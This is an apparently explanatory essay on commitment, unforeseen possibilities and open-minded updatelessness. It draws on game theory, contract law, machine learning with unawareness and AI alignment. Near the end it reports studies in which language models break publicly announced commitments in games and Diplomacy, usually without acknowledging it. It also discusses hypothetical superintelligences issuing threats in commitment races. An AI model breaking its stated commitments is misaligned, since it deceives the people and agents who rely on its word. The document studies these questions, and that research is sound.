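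The proof covers only changes that affect one later decision, whereas closing one's mind affects every later decision. Demski and colleagues suspect that theorems about learning agents will always need some such limit, because an agent can't learn in any finite time how good a permanent change to itself is. This gives Alice a reason to hesitate before closing her mind, particularly since she couldn't reverse the decision if she later thought of something she had missed.

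Others may respond differently to an early commitment than to a later one, even if they never examine how the agent thinks. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay, also titled *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, pointed out that committing early may be correlated with different facts than deciding later. When people program an AI to act in some way, their choice is evidence about what other humans and other evolved species will do. If a superintelligence makes the same choice a thousand years later, it is mostly evidence about other superintelligences. An agent that cares about such correlations might therefore prefer to commit early. Demski agreed that ruling this out takes a big assumption, and said he regards such theorems as checks that a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases.

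### Revising only on stated terms

Alice could keep some of the benefits of openness by announcing in advance when she will revise. She can't name hypotheses she hasn't thought of, but she can describe their effects. For example, she might commit to dare unless public records, compiled before the game, show that more than 10% of drivers dare no matter what their opponents do. This covers crazy drivers, drivers whose steering has jammed, and other kinds that nobody has thought of. An opponent can check the records but can't change them by daring.

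Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. If the records are always right, this policy has an average payoff of −0.6, compared with −1.6 for staying firm and −1 for swerving whenever Alice hears of crazy drivers. If the records are wrong one time in five, the policy still averages −0.88. The trigger doesn't help with discoveries that don't show up in the records, such as a new rule of the game.

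Central banks have a similar problem. A bank that promises low inflation may later be tempted to let prices rise to support employment, and people who foresee this won't believe the promise. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, find that the welfare loss from being unable to commit is large compared with inflation targeting. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. But such a banker lets employment fluctuate too much after large supply shocks, so the ideal weight is large but finite.

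In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann added an escape clause, under which the government can dismiss the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can keep inflation low. After an extreme shock, the threat of dismissal makes the banker respond.

Alice could imitate this by arranging to forfeit 1 to a third party if she revises her policy. She would then lose 2 by swerving, so she would swerve only if her revised prior was above 20%. If the prior was 15% and the true frequency was 2%, she would lose 0.2 per game instead of the 1 she would lose by swerving without the forfeit. If both were 30%, she would lose 2, compared with 3 if she stayed firm and 1 if she swerved without the forfeit. The forfeit makes sense only if she expects to be alarmed often without good reason. She could avoid it by privately resolving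 not to revise her policy when her revised prior is below 20%, but others would find this harder to verify.

A forfeit works less well for new ideas than for economic shocks. Everyone can roughly observe the size of a shock and judge whether it justifies using the clause, but only Alice's own estimate determines whether a new hypothesis is serious enough.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) develops his earlier idea of bargaining between hypotheses into a different compromise. Each hypothesis has a fallback, which is the payoff the agent would get under it by updating, and the agent maximizes the product of the gains over these fallbacks. In Chicken, an updating Alice gets −1 against both types of predictor. Daring would gain her 1 against normal predictors but lose her 9 against crazy ones. If the two types count as separate hypotheses, daring is ruled out because it leaves the crazy one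 below its fallback, however improbable that hypothesis is. Others could easily predict this and undo Alice's commitment just by mentioning crazy predictors. If both types belong to a single hypothesis, she compares their probabilities as before, so the result depends heavily on how she divides her prior into hypotheses.

### Waiting before a commitment binds

The Boomerang protocol is a proposal for reducing the reward for haste in commitment races. The parties publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before that deadline, the party that made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, which the others see only after the deadline. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment, so nobody can make a commitment credible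 before the deadline.

Suppose two drivers commit to dare within a second of each other. Under the protocol, the later driver can make his decision depend on the earlier one's, so he can promise to withdraw if she doesn't. The delay also gives them time to think of other options. In the proposal's example, swerving would cost the later driver 20 and daring would gain the earlier one 10. He realizes that they could both stop, if he publicly admits that she is the braver driver and pays her 1. He then loses only 1 and she gains 11. (This takes an extra rule that lets her decision depend on his.)

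The protocol works only if commitments made elsewhere are less convenient or less credible, which the proposal describes as the hardest part. A driver could also cheat by announcing a decision and paying a trusted third party to seal and submit it. The delay helps only with ideas the parties have before the deadline. Afterwards they are bound by their decisions, like closed-minded agents.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) wouldn't need such a system because they aren't short of time. Each can think as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating the other and reading the other's commitment. Each should also choose a moderate demand and a measured punishment, in case the demands clash.

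In the post's example, two agents divide a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x percent,

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), which gives x = 47.

The clash leaves each of them 3 points worse off than an even split would. By the same formula, two agents that each demanded 60% would get 20% each, so the method depends on agents guessing each other's demands fairly well.

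The post's author soon had doubts, and on 13 April gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough for the other's threats to influence it. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Some agents may be like "rocks with ultimatums", which nobody can bargain with. It seems sensible to make an exception and give in to an agent that became a rock without knowing that others would give in, because the exception can't have encouraged it. But if agents generally make this exception, those that turn themselves into rocks without thinking about it do best, and the race may start again. The author still thought the method might keep small clashes from becoming disasters.

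Another commenter answered that refusing a rock's demand punishes whoever decided to become the rock. If many rocks began as agents seeking an unfair advantage, others will learn to suspect all rocks. The author thought this might be right but was no longer confident that races end fairly. An open-minded Alice makes much the same exception when she swerves for predictors that would have dared whatever her policy was. The exception is unsafe because she can't tell these predictors from normal ones, which also dare if they expect her to swerve.

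## What do incomplete contracts teach about revisable commitments?

People who sign contracts also commit themselves before they have thought of everything, and economists and lawyers have long studied what should happen when something unforeseen occurs. Economists call contracts with gaps *incomplete*. Contracts have gaps because it takes effort to foresee what might happen, to write down what each party should then do, and to get a court to enforce it. If a gap matters later, the parties have to bargain again, and by then one of them may be in a much weaker position.

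### An investment that nobody makes

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1988), showed how the prospect of new bargaining can distort what people do beforehand. For example, a buyer will need a component next year that neither she nor the seller can describe yet. It will be worth 100 to her. It will cost the seller 60 to make, or 10 if he spends 30 on preparation now. They can't write a contract for a component they can't describe, so they will bargain next year and split the gains from trade equally.

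| | Seller prepares | Seller doesn't prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade next year | 90 | 40 |
| Seller's half | 45 | 20 |
| Cost of preparation | 30 | 0 |
| Seller's profit | 15 | 20 |

The seller would pay the whole cost of preparing but keep only half of the 50 it saves. He therefore doesn't prepare, which leaves the two of them 20 worse off in total. Economists call this *hold-up*. Grossman and Hart used it to explain why ownership matters. The owner of a machine decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover, which strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining.

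But this work assumed that contracts have gaps. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, notes that the work had no explicit theory of why they do, which critics considered a major weakness.

### Contracting on payoffs

The critics Klein had in mind were Maskin and Tirole (1999), whose *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* argues that people who can't describe what will happen may still be able to contract on what it will be worth to them. In their simplest example, the contract lets the seller describe a good once the buyer's needs are clear. The buyer can then accept it and pay its full value, or reject it and pay nothing.

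This would solve the problem in the illustration. The seller would get a price of 100 for the right component, so he would earn 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 if he prepared and 40 if he didn't. The buyer would gain nothing from the trade itself, but the seller could pay her 30 in advance, which would leave each with 30. Neither would have to know beforehand what the component is.

Maskin and Tirole generalize this to contracts that label payoffs with arbitrary numbers instead of describing actions. Once the facts are known, one party announces which actions are available and what each is worth to both parties. The other party can challenge the announcement. For example, if the seller claims that an action is worth 20 to him, the buyer can make him choose between it and 21 in cash. If he picks the action, he has understated its value. Large penalties deter both false claims and false challenges.

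The method requires the parties to know every combination of payoffs that could arise and how likely each is, given how much they invest. Maskin and Tirole point out that models of incomplete contracts already assume this, because otherwise the parties couldn't work out whether an investment was worthwhile. They criticize the assumption that parties who can calculate all that still can't write a good contract. Tirole (1999) describes the same tension between rationality and the costs of contracting.

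Even with this foresight, the parties can't replace some unforeseen facts with payoffs. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the color, but a contract that paid only for blue products would give him a perfect incentive to work. If the parties don't foresee the colors, they can't later infer them from what the product is worth to anyone. They have to base his pay on the product's quality, which depends partly on luck.

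### The reply from renegotiation

The seller's contract works only if the buyer can't reopen it. Suppose he has prepared and offers the right component for 100. If she rejects the offer, gains of 90 are still available, so they bargain as they would have without a contract, and he gets 45. He foresees this, so he doesn't prepare.

Hart and Moore replied along these lines in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which gives a rigorous model of why contracts are incomplete. Ilya Segal published a similar model the same year. In both models, the parties might need any of a great many goods and can't commit to not renegotiating. As the environment becomes more complex, even the best contract may do little better than no contract.

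Maskin and Tirole ask why rational parties couldn't rule out renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause under which either one collects a large sum from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Each would then have a reason to expose any new deal. Maskin and Tirole also show that if the parties dislike risk, suitably random penalties can make their method work even if the parties can renegotiate. They accept that renegotiation is common in practice, but say that nobody has explained it in terms of fully rational parties.

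For revisable commitments, it matters how often the buyer would reopen the contract. Suppose new ideas lead her to do so with probability r. By preparing, the seller gains 20 if she keeps to the contract and loses 5 if she doesn't, so he prepares if

20(1 − r) > 5r, which means r < 80%.

A partner may therefore rely on a commitment even if it has a fair chance of being revised. But if preparation cost 45 instead of 30, he would gain 5 or lose 20, and he would prepare only if r was below 20%. Revisability is most damaging when a partner has to invest a lot for a small return.

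### When the payoffs are unforeseen too

Maskin and Tirole's argument doesn't cover people who are unaware in the way Alice was. She knew how bad a crash would be for her, but not that always daring could lead to one, so a contract based on her payoffs would have used the wrong probabilities. In 1999 Tirole doubted that people could form probabilities over payoffs from events they can't conceive of, or that two parties would form the same ones.

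A catch-all helps to some extent, because the buyer and seller could estimate how likely an unlisted event is and how much it might cost them, then agree on who should bear the loss. They may well disagree about these estimates, but Maskin and Tirole suspect that disagreement about probabilities would change which contract is best without undermining their theorem. However, the theorem still assumes that the parties have listed all the possible payoffs, and a catch-all with a guessed value doesn't do that.

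Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) models parties who know they may be missing something. A buyer and a seller have a standard design, which may turn out to be wrong for the buyer. Before signing, the buyer can put effort into thinking about alternatives. If he finds a better design, describing it to the seller reveals that it is right, so the buyer can't charge for the idea.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, that the standard design has a 20% chance of being wrong. A wrong design is worth 50 less to the buyer, and correcting it after delivery costs 10. The correction therefore yields a gain of 40. The seller bargains for half of that, so a late correction costs the buyer 10 + 20 = 30. The buyer could instead spend 4 on thinking before signing, which would be certain to reveal any mistake.

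Thinking costs 4 but saves the two parties only 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so it wastes 2. The buyer still thinks, because if the seller expects him to and sets the price accordingly, not thinking would lose him 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average. He would be 3 better off if he could credibly promise not to think, because the seller would then lower the price of the standard design by 5 to allow for the chance of a hold-up. But the promise wouldn't be credible, because once he had the discount, he would gain by secretly thinking anyway.

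Agents in a commitment race think too little before committing because they fear committing too late, whereas Tirole's buyer thinks too much because he fears what the seller will charge to correct the contract. Tirole finds that once the buyer has signed, he has no reason to keep looking for mistakes, because he can no longer avoid the hold-up. A closed-minded agent is in much the same position after committing, but an open-minded one can still act on what it discovers later.

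### What an insurer leaves out

Tirole's parties know that something may be missing. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) describes an insurance customer who has no such suspicion. The insurer knows everything that could damage her property, but she has thought of only some of these dangers, and she becomes aware of others only if the contract mentions them. If she has never thought about tsunamis, for instance, she will start to consider them when she reads that her policy covers them.

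In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, an owner has a property worth 10. She is aware of only one kind of damage, which costs 8.79, and she believes it is certain to happen. In fact its probability is 1%, and there is a 99% chance of another kind of damage, which costs 9. The insurer can sell her full cover against the first kind for 8.79. He has to pay out only 1% of the time, so his expected profit is 0.99 × 8.79, or about 8.70.

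The insurer leaves the second kind of damage out of the contract because the owner would not buy one that covered both. When she reads about the second kind, she has to decide how likely it is. Filiz-Ozbay requires her to keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew, much as reverse Bayesianism does, and to hold beliefs under which the offer is the insurer's best one. In this example, no beliefs meet the second requirement and also make her want to buy. If she thought the larger damage likely enough to pay for the cover, she would have to conclude that the insurer would have earned more by not mentioning it.

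Competition among insurers can help. There is always an equilibrium in which they all mention every danger and make no profit. They are certain to tell the customer about at least one new danger if some unmentioned danger is at least as bad for her as facing the known ones uninsured, because an insurer who pointed it out could win her from the others. Competition doesn't help if nobody would profit from informing the unaware party, as with Alice's predictors.

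A party who is unaware may also hand over too much control. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, the more an investor is unaware of, the larger the set of projects she tends to let an expert choose from, which gives the expert more reason to keep her unaware. An agent that lets a better-informed adviser choose its policy could likewise give the adviser too much control and a reason to keep it unaware.

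### How the law handles the unforeseen

Filiz-Ozbay notes that courts can protect customers whose insurers concealed a relevant danger, but that it is hard to prove an omission was deliberate. Courts more often deal with events that neither side mentioned, and they have developed several doctrines for this.

In the English case *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use Krell's rooms in Pall Mall on the two days planned for Edward VII's coronation processions. The written agreement didn't mention the coronation. The king fell ill, the processions did not take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. The rooms were still usable, but the Court of Appeal excused him because both sides had understood the processions to be the foundation of the contract. This doctrine, called *frustration of purpose*, is narrow. In another case that year, the same court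 made a man pay for a boat he had hired for the king's naval review, even though the review was cancelled, because he could still have cruised round the fleet.

*Impracticability* excuses someone whose own obligations have become unreasonably hard to perform. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, a seller need not deliver if the contract rested on a basic assumption that some event would not happen, and it happens. A rise in costs is not usually enough. But in a 1916 California case, a court excused a builder from taking all the gravel he had promised to take from a piece of land, because the gravel that remained was under water and would have cost ten or twelve times the normal amount to extract.

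Treaty law has a similar rule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that results from its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary argued, among other things, that people had since learned much more about the environmental effects. The court held that this didn't release Hungary from the treaty, because such advances weren't completely unforeseen and the treaty already contained provisions for adapting to them.

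Courts can also add a missing term. Under one English test, they do so if the term is so obvious that both parties would have agreed to it at once if a bystander had suggested it during negotiations. More generally, many lawyers and economists think courts should fill gaps with the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had considered the matter. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes choose a term the better-informed party would dislike, to give that party a reason to disclose what it knows. For example, if policies covered every danger they didn't exclude, Filiz-Ozbay's insurer would have to mention the larger damage to avoid paying for it.

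### Hypothetical terms and the open-minded prior

A court that fills a gap in this way asks almost the same question as an open-minded agent. Both imagine the original decision being made with awareness of the missing possibility, and both have to set aside what happened next. The king's illness doesn't show that Krell and Henry should have thought it likely, just as the predictor's daring shouldn't raise Alice's prior for crazy predictors.

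The court's question is harder than Alice's in one way, because it concerns a bargain between two people. Suppose Krell and Henry had given postponement a probability of 2%. Krell might have accepted £75 payable in any event, or £75/0.98 = £76.53 payable only if the processions went ahead. His expected income would have been the same, so we can't tell from the probability which they would have chosen. A court needs a further reason to choose between them, for example that Krell could have let the rooms again for the new date. Alice has only her own preferences to consult, so she can normally work out what she should do from her revised prior.

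To supply the missing judgment, courts look at what the parties, or reasonable people in their position, would have accepted at the time. Macé and colleagues instead ask which prior the agent now believes it should have had. If Alice has changed her mind about how to set priors, their method would use her new standards, while a court's would hold her to the old ones.

Courts also keep to what a contract says, adding a term only where it is silent and releasing a party only if the unforeseen event destroys the basis of the agreement. Alice's policy wasn't silent, since under it she was to dare if the predictor dared. She still reconsiders the whole policy and switches for any gain, however small, whereas no court would release Henry from his contract for a small gain. With a revised prior of 11%, daring is worth −1.1 and swerving −1, so she switches for an expected gain of 0.1.

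The most important difference is that a contract contains promises, while Alice's policy of daring is closer to a threat. Henry's promise to pay benefited Krell, who could go to court if Henry tried to get out of it. Alice's policy benefits only her, and a normal predictor would gain if she revised it, so nobody will object if her reasons for revising it are poor. Contract law is therefore a better guide for commitments that others want the agent to keep, such as a promise to deliver a component, than for commitments meant to make others give way.

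Courts sometimes protect people from revisions forced on them. In a 1902 American case, fishermen had sailed to Alaska and then refused to work unless their employer paid them more. The employer agreed because it couldn't replace them before the season ended, and the court declined to enforce the new terms. UE-OMU, the variant of open-mindedness that guards against exploitation, has a similar purpose but is much blunter, because it blocks any revision that some adversary could profit from inducing, whereas the court looked at how this particular revision came about.

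### AI alignment as incomplete contracting

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI systems. A system's designers give it a reward function, which scores its behavior, but the function never captures everything that they and other people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to an employment contract that doesn't cover every situation. In a standard example from AI safety, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase even though the contract didn't mention it.

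Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the structure outside the contract. People fill gaps in a contract by drawing on law, custom and a sense of what others would think of them. The researchers therefore propose work on AI systems that can reason as people do when relating an incomplete contract to these rules. A longer reward function would not be enough, since its designers would still fail to foresee some situations.

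*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) builds on this work and comes closer to the lawyers' hypothetical agreement. It argues that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach, using rules of thumb where working out the full agreement would take too much effort. This would give a system some guidance when its instructions don't cover a situation. The system would still have to know who is affected and what they could object to, and it may be unaware of either.

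### Commitments without a court

An AI system that serves people can draw on their laws and customs to fill gaps in a commitment, but two systems that have committed themselves against each other may have nothing comparable. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's commitment race, for example, use different formulas for a fair division. If each fills a gap with the terms that reasonable parties would have agreed to, they will fill it differently, and each will regard the other's version as a breach.

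There is also no neutral judge of what was unforeseen. Henry couldn't keep his money just by announcing that he had never thought of a postponement, but Alice decides for herself whether a hypothesis is new to her, what prior it deserves and whether it changes her policy. Even if she is honest, others can't easily tell. She could deposit a dated record of the possibilities she had considered before committing, so that she couldn't later pass off an old idea as a new one. But the record wouldn't show what prior a new idea deserved.

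Treaties are a closer precedent than private contracts, because states usually can't be taken to court without their consent. But states still share a body of law, deal with one another repeatedly and have reputations to protect. Agents that meet once, or that can't inspect each other's past, lack even these.

Such agents might do better with commitments that need less interpretation. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit not to consider outcomes outside the list, and later bargain freely over those on it. A shorter list better protects investments but leaves less room to adapt. Two AIs could similarly agree never to demand more than 60% of a resource and leave the exact division open. Anyone could check whether a demand exceeded the limit without asking what either AI had foreseen. But a list of permitted outcomes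 also excludes good ones that nobody had thought of when it was written, so the parties would need to describe its limits broadly enough to include them.

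## How do machine learning systems handle new hypotheses?

Any AI system that commits itself to a policy will eventually encounter something its designers left out. Some machine learning systems can add new categories, actions or theories while they run, but most choose them from a range fixed in advance.

### Room for new categories

Suppose a program sorts Alice's past opponents into types without knowing how many types there are. Statisticians often use a *Dirichlet process* for this. It has a setting called the concentration, α, which controls how readily it adds categories. After n observations,

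P(the next one starts a new category) = α / (n + α).

Each new observation either starts a new category or joins an existing one. The probability that it joins a particular category is proportional to the number of observations already in it. With a concentration of 1, the next observation after 99 others starts a new category with probability 1/(99 + 1), or 1/100. On average, the first 100 observations fall into 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 categories, or about five.

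This works like a catch-all with a definite rule for its probability. But a Dirichlet process also needs a *base distribution*, chosen by the designer at the start, which sets how likely a new category is to have any given features. Suppose the program describes each type of opponent by its chance of daring, and the base distribution makes all chances from 0 to 1 equally likely. When a new type appears, the program only has to conditionalize, because it already gave types of that kind some probability. An updateless agent could plan for all of them beforehand. The program is uncertain which categories exist, but it isn't unaware of them in the way Anna was unaware of en passant. However, if nobody included the ability to predict Alice's policy among the features, the program will never learn that opponents differ in it.

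### Actions the learner hasn't found

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice. An agent moves between states and collects rewards, and what happens next depends only on its present state and action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the model to an agent that knows only some of the available actions and realizes that there may be others. The agent can choose a special action, *explore*, which may reveal a new one. Someone playing a video game without instructions explores by trying different buttons, and a mathematician by looking for new ways to prove a theorem.

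Let D(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds when one action is left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most e^−(D(1) + … + D(t)). If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the chance of failure shrinks to zero, and Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best possible average reward. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee getting that close. The table shows three cases.

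| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Found within 10 attempts | Found within 100 | Found within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% |

In the last case, the learner has a 50% chance of never finding the action, no matter how long it explores. Knowing that exactly one action is missing, and how valuable it is, doesn't help the learner find it. Similarly, a mathematician can know how valuable a proof would be without having any idea how to prove the theorem.

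The learner has to be given D, so the theory assumes an answer to the question of how likely the learner is to be missing something, which also troubled agents with a catch-all. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t + j) when j actions are left to find, so larger problems are harder to explore. A learner that has explored 100 times and found nothing can't rule out that 900 actions remain, because it would then have had a 90% chance of finding nothing. If it knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can work out how long to search. Otherwise it may stop with a small fraction of the reward it could have had.

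Halpern and colleagues consider undiscovered states less of a problem than undiscovered actions, because a learner can find new states by trying actions it already knows. This is reasonable for a learner that plays many times and cares about its average reward, but Alice plays only once, and she would discover crazy predictors by crashing into one.

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) apply the model to a humanoid robot that learns to walk by itself. The robot can make a vast number of movements, only a few of which are useful, and they treat it as unaware of which ones are. Exploring then amounts to searching a very long list, whereas Anna had no list that included en passant.

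### New variables from an expert

A learner may also be unaware of facts that it ought to observe. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, imagine an agent that prescribes a drug without knowing that it has harmful side effects in people with a certain gene. They object to representing such gaps by an infinite supply of unnamed hidden variables, because an agent couldn't use these to explain its decisions or ask anyone for help.

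The agent learns new concepts from an expert, who suggests a better action when the agent has been doing badly. Suppose the expert recommends drug A over drug B for one patient and B over A for another, and the two patients look identical to the agent. The agent takes the advice at face value, so it concludes that the patients must differ in some way it hasn't noticed. It asks what the difference is, and the expert names a gene. The agent couldn't have named the gene on its own, but it could tell that something was missing and describe it well enough to ask.

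Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. They ran each experiment 100 times, with 5,000 trials per run. The agent began each run aware of one action and one outcome. It reached the best policy on all three problems, and learned faster than a version that reset its beliefs to its original prior at every discovery. When the expert tolerated more mistakes, the agent learned more slowly and ended up with a worse policy, because the expert stopped naming new actions once the agent was doing well enough.

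*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* found similar results in tasks with many steps. In one task, a robot fetches coffee and may get wet on the way. When its expert was tolerant, the robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella. In a larger task, with 14 variables and 14 actions, keeping old beliefs again led to faster learning.

These results are good evidence that a learner should keep what it has learned when its awareness grows. But these agents carry their old conclusions into each new prior, which an updateless agent must not do, and they delete the data behind those conclusions. The version that resets returns to a prior free of evidence, but it also forgets the evidence. An open-minded agent would have to keep both that prior and the evidence, since its policy says how to respond to what it has seen. These agents also rely on an expert who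 is always truthful and helpful, whereas Alice's opponents choose what to tell her.

### Language models that propose hypotheses

A *language model*, a system trained to predict text, can take over part of the expert's role by suggesting hypotheses. Several recent systems pair one with a separate program that weighs the suggestions. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses the familiar problem that updating on more data won't introduce the right equation if it isn't among the candidates. In the paper's system, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations, for example for how fast an enzyme works under different conditions. A numerical program fits each equation to all the data so far, keeps those with the most support, and picks the next experiment. The program then reports where the equations went wrong, and the language model proposes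 more. On four sets of simulated scientific problems, the system ended with a lower prediction error than any rival method and found the exact equation more often.

The program gives every equation on its current list the same prior weight. This is the principle of indifference again, so an idea that appears in several versions gets a larger share of the weight. The program removes duplicates, though close variants might still get through. It also counts the data that prompted a new equation as full evidence for that equation. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that this can mislead an open-minded Bayesian. The risk is smaller here because the program penalizes equations that could have fitted almost any data, and further experiments test the equations it keeps.

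*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests revisions to hypotheses written in ordinary language. The system always accepts a revision that makes the current batch of data more likely. If a revision makes the data half as likely, the system accepts it half the time. This rule doesn't include a prior, so how plausible a revision was beforehand matters only through what the language model tends to suggest.

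Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use an explicit prior that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. To explain how people learn from a few examples, they used 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. With a budget of five suggestions from a language model, their system matched people's average accuracy far better than an earlier program with a budget of 500,000.

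Considering so few hypotheses makes conclusions depend on the order of the evidence. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the rule is "numbers around 30", and they stick to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore it. The system reproduced both effects. An ideal Bayesian with a complete list of hypotheses would reach the same beliefs whatever the order. An open-minded agent that gets its ideas from what it observes could have the same weakness, and two such agents could end up with different priors after seeing the same things.

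A message can also determine which hypotheses a system considers. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent must work out the rules of a game. Even with only five objects, there are more than 10^20 possible sets of rules. If the agent receives the message "yellow kills you", a language model raises the probability that it tries rules that fit the message. The agent averages the language model's probabilities with its usual ones. To illustrate with invented figures, if the agent would normally try a rule one time in a million and the language model gives that rule 40%, the chance rises to about 20%. The agent could already represent this rule before it received the message, which only made the agent more likely to try it.

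### Do language models keep their promises?

An agent that follows a policy also has to stick to it when another action looks better. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine earlier-generation language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games. The researchers told each model the rules, the action it had supposedly announced in public and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private.

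On average, the nine models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They departed from it 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. Another language model graded their written reasoning and, for most of the nine, usually found no acknowledgment that they were breaking a promise.

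The models in this experiment hadn't chosen their promises, had instructions to maximize their own outcome, and faced no penalty for breaking their word, so the results don't show that language models can't commit. The researchers also gave them the complete rules from the start, so the experiment didn't test how a model responds to a possibility it had overlooked.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises that language models chose to make while playing the board game Diplomacy, over eight games per model. The models most often broke promises to support another player or to attack. These promises are closer to real commitments, but the situation can change between a promise and the move it concerns. A model may break a promise because it has thought of something new or because it never intended to keep it, and a betrayal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

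### What a test of open-mindedness would need

None of these studies tests open-minded updatelessness in a trained system. Such a test is hard to design, partly because a language model has no explicit prior. Researchers can ask it for a probability, but the answer may depend on how they phrase the question, and the model may not act on it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the prior in a separate program. The prior then belongs to the model and the program together, so a test would have to cover both.

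It is also unclear what a language model is aware of. Its training data probably mentions reckless drivers many times, yet the model may leave them out when it plans for a game of Chicken. It is then aware of them in one of Romanovskiy's senses, because it can entertain the possibility, but not in the sense he prefers, because it hasn't considered them in its current reasoning. A prompt that mentions them makes the model aware in the second sense without teaching it anything. This awareness may be temporary, since the next conversation can start without the idea.

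Further training can give a model concepts it lacked. But training may also change its other probabilities and its preferences, so researchers can't assume the result is the same agent with one more hypothesis. Training also makes it harder to say when time 0 was. If time 0 was the start of the conversation, everything the model learned in training can go into its prior. If it was earlier, some of that training counts as evidence, and there is no obvious way to remove its effect from the prior.

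Language models have one advantage over Alice, who can't forget that the predictor dared. Researchers can ask a fresh copy of a model how common crazy predictors are without telling it what this one did.

A simple experiment could use Alice's game. Researchers would describe only normal predictors and have the model write a policy. They would then tell it that the predictor has dared and introduce the crazy type, along with records from before the game that put the type's frequency at 5% in some runs and 50% in others. Among models that had planned to dare, a closed-minded or an updating one would act the same way whichever frequency it was given, while an open-minded one would choose based on the records. But a model that had lost track of the predictor's move might make the same choices as an open-minded one, because it would compare the same two expected values. The researchers could check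 for this by asking the model what will happen if it dares, since an updateless agent would know that daring would lead to a crash.
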